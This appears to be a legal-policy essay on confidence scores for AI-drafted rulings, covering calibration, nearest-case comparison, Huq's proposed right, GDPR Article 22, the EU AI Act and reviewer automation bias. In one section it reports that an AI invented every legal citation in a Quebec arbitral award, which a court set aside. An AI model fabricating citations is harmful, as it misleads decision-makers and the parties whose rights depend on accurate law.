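| Similar cases | In six of the eight closest cases, the tribunal accepted a dated copy without proof of posting. In the other two, a later message from the landlord contradicted the copy |

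The probabilities of the three findings multiply to 72% if their errors are independent, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the posting date. The reviewer can therefore ask the landlord for the certificate without rechecking the floor. The reviewer also has a reason to distrust the 76%, because the two exceptions among the similar cases share the fact that makes this case unusual.

A rough calculation shows how much the request helps. Suppose that in 76 of 100 such disputes the landlord posted the list in time, that 80% of those landlords can produce a certificate and that none of the others can. Confirming every draft would leave 24 factual errors about the date. If the reviewer first asks for the certificate, 61 landlords produce it. Of the 39 who don't, 15 posted the list in time and 24 did not, so ordering full repayment in all 39 cases leaves 15 errors.

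The longer note directs the reviewer to the posting date, which may draw attention away from something the system missed altogether, such as a clause that takes the tenancy outside this law. None of the display experiments described earlier tested such a note on legal drafts. An agency could test for this effect by having some reviewers read the file before they see the note, then comparing the errors they catch with those caught by reviewers who see the note first.

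### The nearest past case

The list of similar cases in the note follows Lau and Biedermann's proposal to test a single output by finding the most similar past case, which they call the nearest neighbour. Lawyers similarly argue from precedents that are "on point", and the search doesn't require the system's source code.

The software converts each case into a list of numbers and calculates how far apart the lists are. Lau and Biedermann show one simple way of doing this with three song titles:

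1. Count how often each word occurs in each title.
2. Divide each count by the square root of the sum of the title's squared counts, so that longer titles don't weigh more.
3. Subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

"Lightly Row, Gently Row" is 0.72 from "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" and 1.41 from "Speed, Bonnie Boat", with which it shares no words.

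What a reviewer should conclude depends on how close the nearest case is and how it ended.

| Nearest past case | Its outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Same as the draft | The draft is about as trustworthy as that case |
| Close | Different from the draft | The new case is borderline, or the system draws the line badly; look further |
| Distant | Same or different | The system has no real precedent; treat the draft with scepticism |

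Lau and Biedermann apply the scheme to risk scores. The nearest neighbour is then the person in the training data who most resembles the defendant, and the data record whether that person reoffended. They suggest that a judge may have reason to disregard the score if nobody in the data is similar. The method can also help explain a mistake. In their example, a party to a lawsuit uses software to select the documents it must hand over, and the software misses an important one. If someone marked a nearly identical training document as irrelevant, the training probably caused the mistake.

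The outcome of a single similar case is weak statistical evidence. If the landlord wins 76% of similar cases, the closest one will have gone to the tenant about a quarter of the time, even when the system's probability is exactly right. Lau and Biedermann allow for looking at more cases, but a handful is still weak evidence. Six out of eight, as in the deposit note, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 41% to 93%. The past cases are more useful for their facts, because a reviewer can read why the tribunal ruled as it did and judge whether the same reason applies.

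The method also fails if the software measures closeness badly. "The tenant gave notice to the landlord" and "the landlord gave notice to the tenant" contain the same words, so the calculation above gives them a distance of zero. Newer systems take word order into account, but they could still match two files because both concern a kitchen floor, even though the dispute is about a deadline. Lau and Biedermann mention facial recognition software that fails to match two pictures of the same actor because of a pair of glasses. They add that software can detect real patterns that people miss, such as early signs of Alzheimer's disease. This helps less in a legal dispute, because a reviewer can't justify a ruling by a similarity that no lawyer can identify.

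An agency using a large language model usually can't search the training data for similar cases, because the developer doesn't release it, but it can search its own archive of decided cases. The cases it finds don't indicate what the system learned from, though the reviewer can still compare their facts and outcomes with the draft decision. Lau and Biedermann present searching for similar cases as a supplement to the usual tests of accuracy. If a tribunal has misread the posting rule for years, the closest cases will all contain the same mistake.

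### A right to a well-calibrated decision

A careful agency could adopt such notes voluntarily, but whether the parties can demand anything similar is a legal question. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision-maker: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the decision process, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right. Where machines are suitable decision-makers, he tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

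By his definition, a tool is well calibrated if it doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. A system could satisfy both conditions and still be miscalibrated in the statistical sense, for example by marking rulings 99% when only 95% of them are right. Industry standards would not currently prevent this, since developers rarely publish calibration figures. Even a right to statistical calibration would do little for a party, because a system can satisfy it by marking every draft 90%, as system A does.

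The right would also be limited in scope. Huq thinks machines suit high-volume decisions with plenty of historical data, such as welfare claims and bail. He excludes many questions that courts decide at trial because they have an ethical or normative element. A draft judgment or award on a contested contract would often fall outside the right.

The right Huq proposes would also be hard to enforce, because a claimant who suspects bad calibration would need the agency's audit records to prove it. Huq doubts that scattered individuals can correct an imbalance of power by asserting a right to a human decision, and the same doubt applies to his own proposal. He mentions frequent auditing as one protection against over-reliance on machines. Requiring agencies to audit their coefficients and publish the results would also protect claimants who never complain.

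### Scores that people always follow

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets a person refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Whether this right applies therefore depends on how much a human contributes to the decision. Huq notes that the article covers private bodies and some, but not all, state bodies.

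In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied this idea to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. According to Barot, bank employees formally made the lending decisions but systematically relied on the score and never contested it. The court concluded that their involvement was not meaningful and treated the score as a fully automated decision. By the same reasoning, an agency whose officials sign every draft marked 98% might be making automated decisions. Huq reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a comparable position in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

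Reviewers who agree with nearly every draft may still be checking them. Of the 800 drafts that system B marks 98%, only 16 are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of those errors would disagree with 8 drafts, or 1%, while reviewers who read nothing would disagree with none. The agency could tell the two groups apart by planting 20 drafts with known errors and withdrawing them before release. Reviewers who catch half of such errors would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 20.

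An agency can also state in advance how often it expects reviewers to disagree with the system. Lau and Biedermann quote the guide to COMPAS, a US risk score, which says staff can be expected to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases and asks them to record why. For a drafting system, the audited error rate in each confidence band would be a better benchmark than a single figure for all files.

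When only low-confidence drafts are sent to a person, an algorithm chooses which decisions people make. Barot points out that this choice is itself automated. Barot thinks such a design doesn't meet EU requirements unless people are also involved at several other points.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, these include systems that help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution. One of the Commission's examples, a system that drafts decisions in small claims, gets no exemption because it has so much influence on the decision. *Clashing Frameworks* (2025), an article on the Act and arbitration, explains that private dispute resolution can fall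 within the high-risk class when its outcome has legal effects.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires developers to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, limitations and level of accuracy. *Article 14* requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

An overall accuracy figure such as "90% accurate" doesn't help a reviewer interpret a draft marked 72%, and the Act requires developers to make interpretation possible. I read this to mean that a developer who displays a coefficient should also have to state its reference outcome and its audited error rate. The provisions I have described don't mention calibration, so courts or regulators would have to adopt that reading.

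The duty concerning automation bias may be harder to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn reviewers about over-reliance but doesn't control their deadlines, which the court sets.

None of these duties applies yet to systems used in the administration of justice. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, they will apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public court could therefore keep using an existing drafting tool, unchanged, until August 2030 without meeting these duties, and a private arbitral institution could do so for longer.

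### An award based on invented cases

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court had to decide how much an arbitrator may leave to AI. A clinic had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health institution, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it was filed too late, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports. AI had invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court set the award aside on 22 April 2026.

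The claimants argued that the award was contrary to public policy and that the arbitrator had delegated part of his authority to AI. The court rejected the public policy argument because an arbitrator's error of law is not grounds for annulment, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains. It accepted the delegation argument. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may stand if the use was minimal or secondary.

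Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when there are no invented citations to expose it. A coefficient alone would not reveal it. An arbitrator who signs a draft marked 98% without reading it relies on the software more than one who spends a day on a draft marked 58%. A record of which findings the arbitrator checked, what evidence they requested and what changed would be better evidence. The longer deposit note could produce such a record if the reviewer had to answer each doubt in writing, though a hurried reviewer could answer without thinking.

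Quebec's courts have since adopted stricter guidelines for their judges. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, reports that judges may use generative AI to revise or translate text they have written, but not to assess evidence, decide the outcome or draft reasons. A judge who follows these guidelines can't start from an automated ruling, even if it comes with a good confidence note.

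### Whether the parties should see the coefficient

The parties are often best placed to resolve a doubt. In the deposit dispute, only the landlord can produce the certificate of posting. Disclosing the number to them also seems fair, because a number that influenced the reviewer may have affected the result, and a party who never saw it could not challenge it. The AI Arbitrator's procedure allows only partial disclosure, since the parties see its summaries but not its draft award.

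The coefficient describes the draft, not the final ruling. Once the landlord has produced the certificate, the reviewer may be almost certain of an order whose draft was rated 72%. A tenant who sees only the 72% might appeal against a ruling that is no longer in doubt. If the parties see the number earlier, the landlord may expect to win because of it and refuse a reasonable settlement.

The reviewer can avoid most of these problems by disclosing the doubt before the ruling without giving the number. The reviewer would ask both parties when the landlord posted the list and what proves it. The agency can publish its audit counts. The coefficient can stay in the case record, with an explanation of what it means and the reviewer's response, for a party who asks for it after the ruling.

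### A low coefficient as a ground of appeal

A low coefficient should not be a ground of appeal on its own. Most of the rulings that system B marks 58% are right, so the number justifies reading the file but not reversing the ruling. Restricting appeals to those rulings would leave the losing parties in the 16 wrong rulings marked 98% without a remedy. If low coefficients led to appeals, an agency would also have a reason to choose a system that rarely reports them.

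Huq discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith that helps explain what such an appeal would lack. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. If the screen was another colour, the owner made an unlucky guess, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. A party who appeals because of a 58% coefficient is in the owner's position, whereas a party who shows that the reviewer overlooked the certificate is in the friend's and has identified a mistake that the appeal court can correct.

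The coefficient could still have a smaller role. A court that chooses which appeals to hear could treat a low coefficient as a reason to look at the file, as long as a high one never blocked an appeal. The coefficient could also support a complaint about procedure. If the note identified the missing certificate and the reviewer signed the draft without asking for it, the tenant could argue that nobody really decided the point. After the Quebec decision, that may be a stronger argument in arbitration than a claim that the award is wrong in law.

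Even this limited use would be a departure for appeal courts. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Calibrating Legal Judgments*, observe that these courts do not openly adjust their review to the past judgments of the judge below. People often make such adjustments, as when a traveller discounts praise for a hotel from someone who praises every hotel. Schauer and Spellman think the courts' refusal seems perverse, and they allow that some courts may make the adjustment without admitting it. An appeal court that gave weight to a machine's coefficient would be relying on a record of past results, which it officially ignores when it reviews a human judge's ruling.
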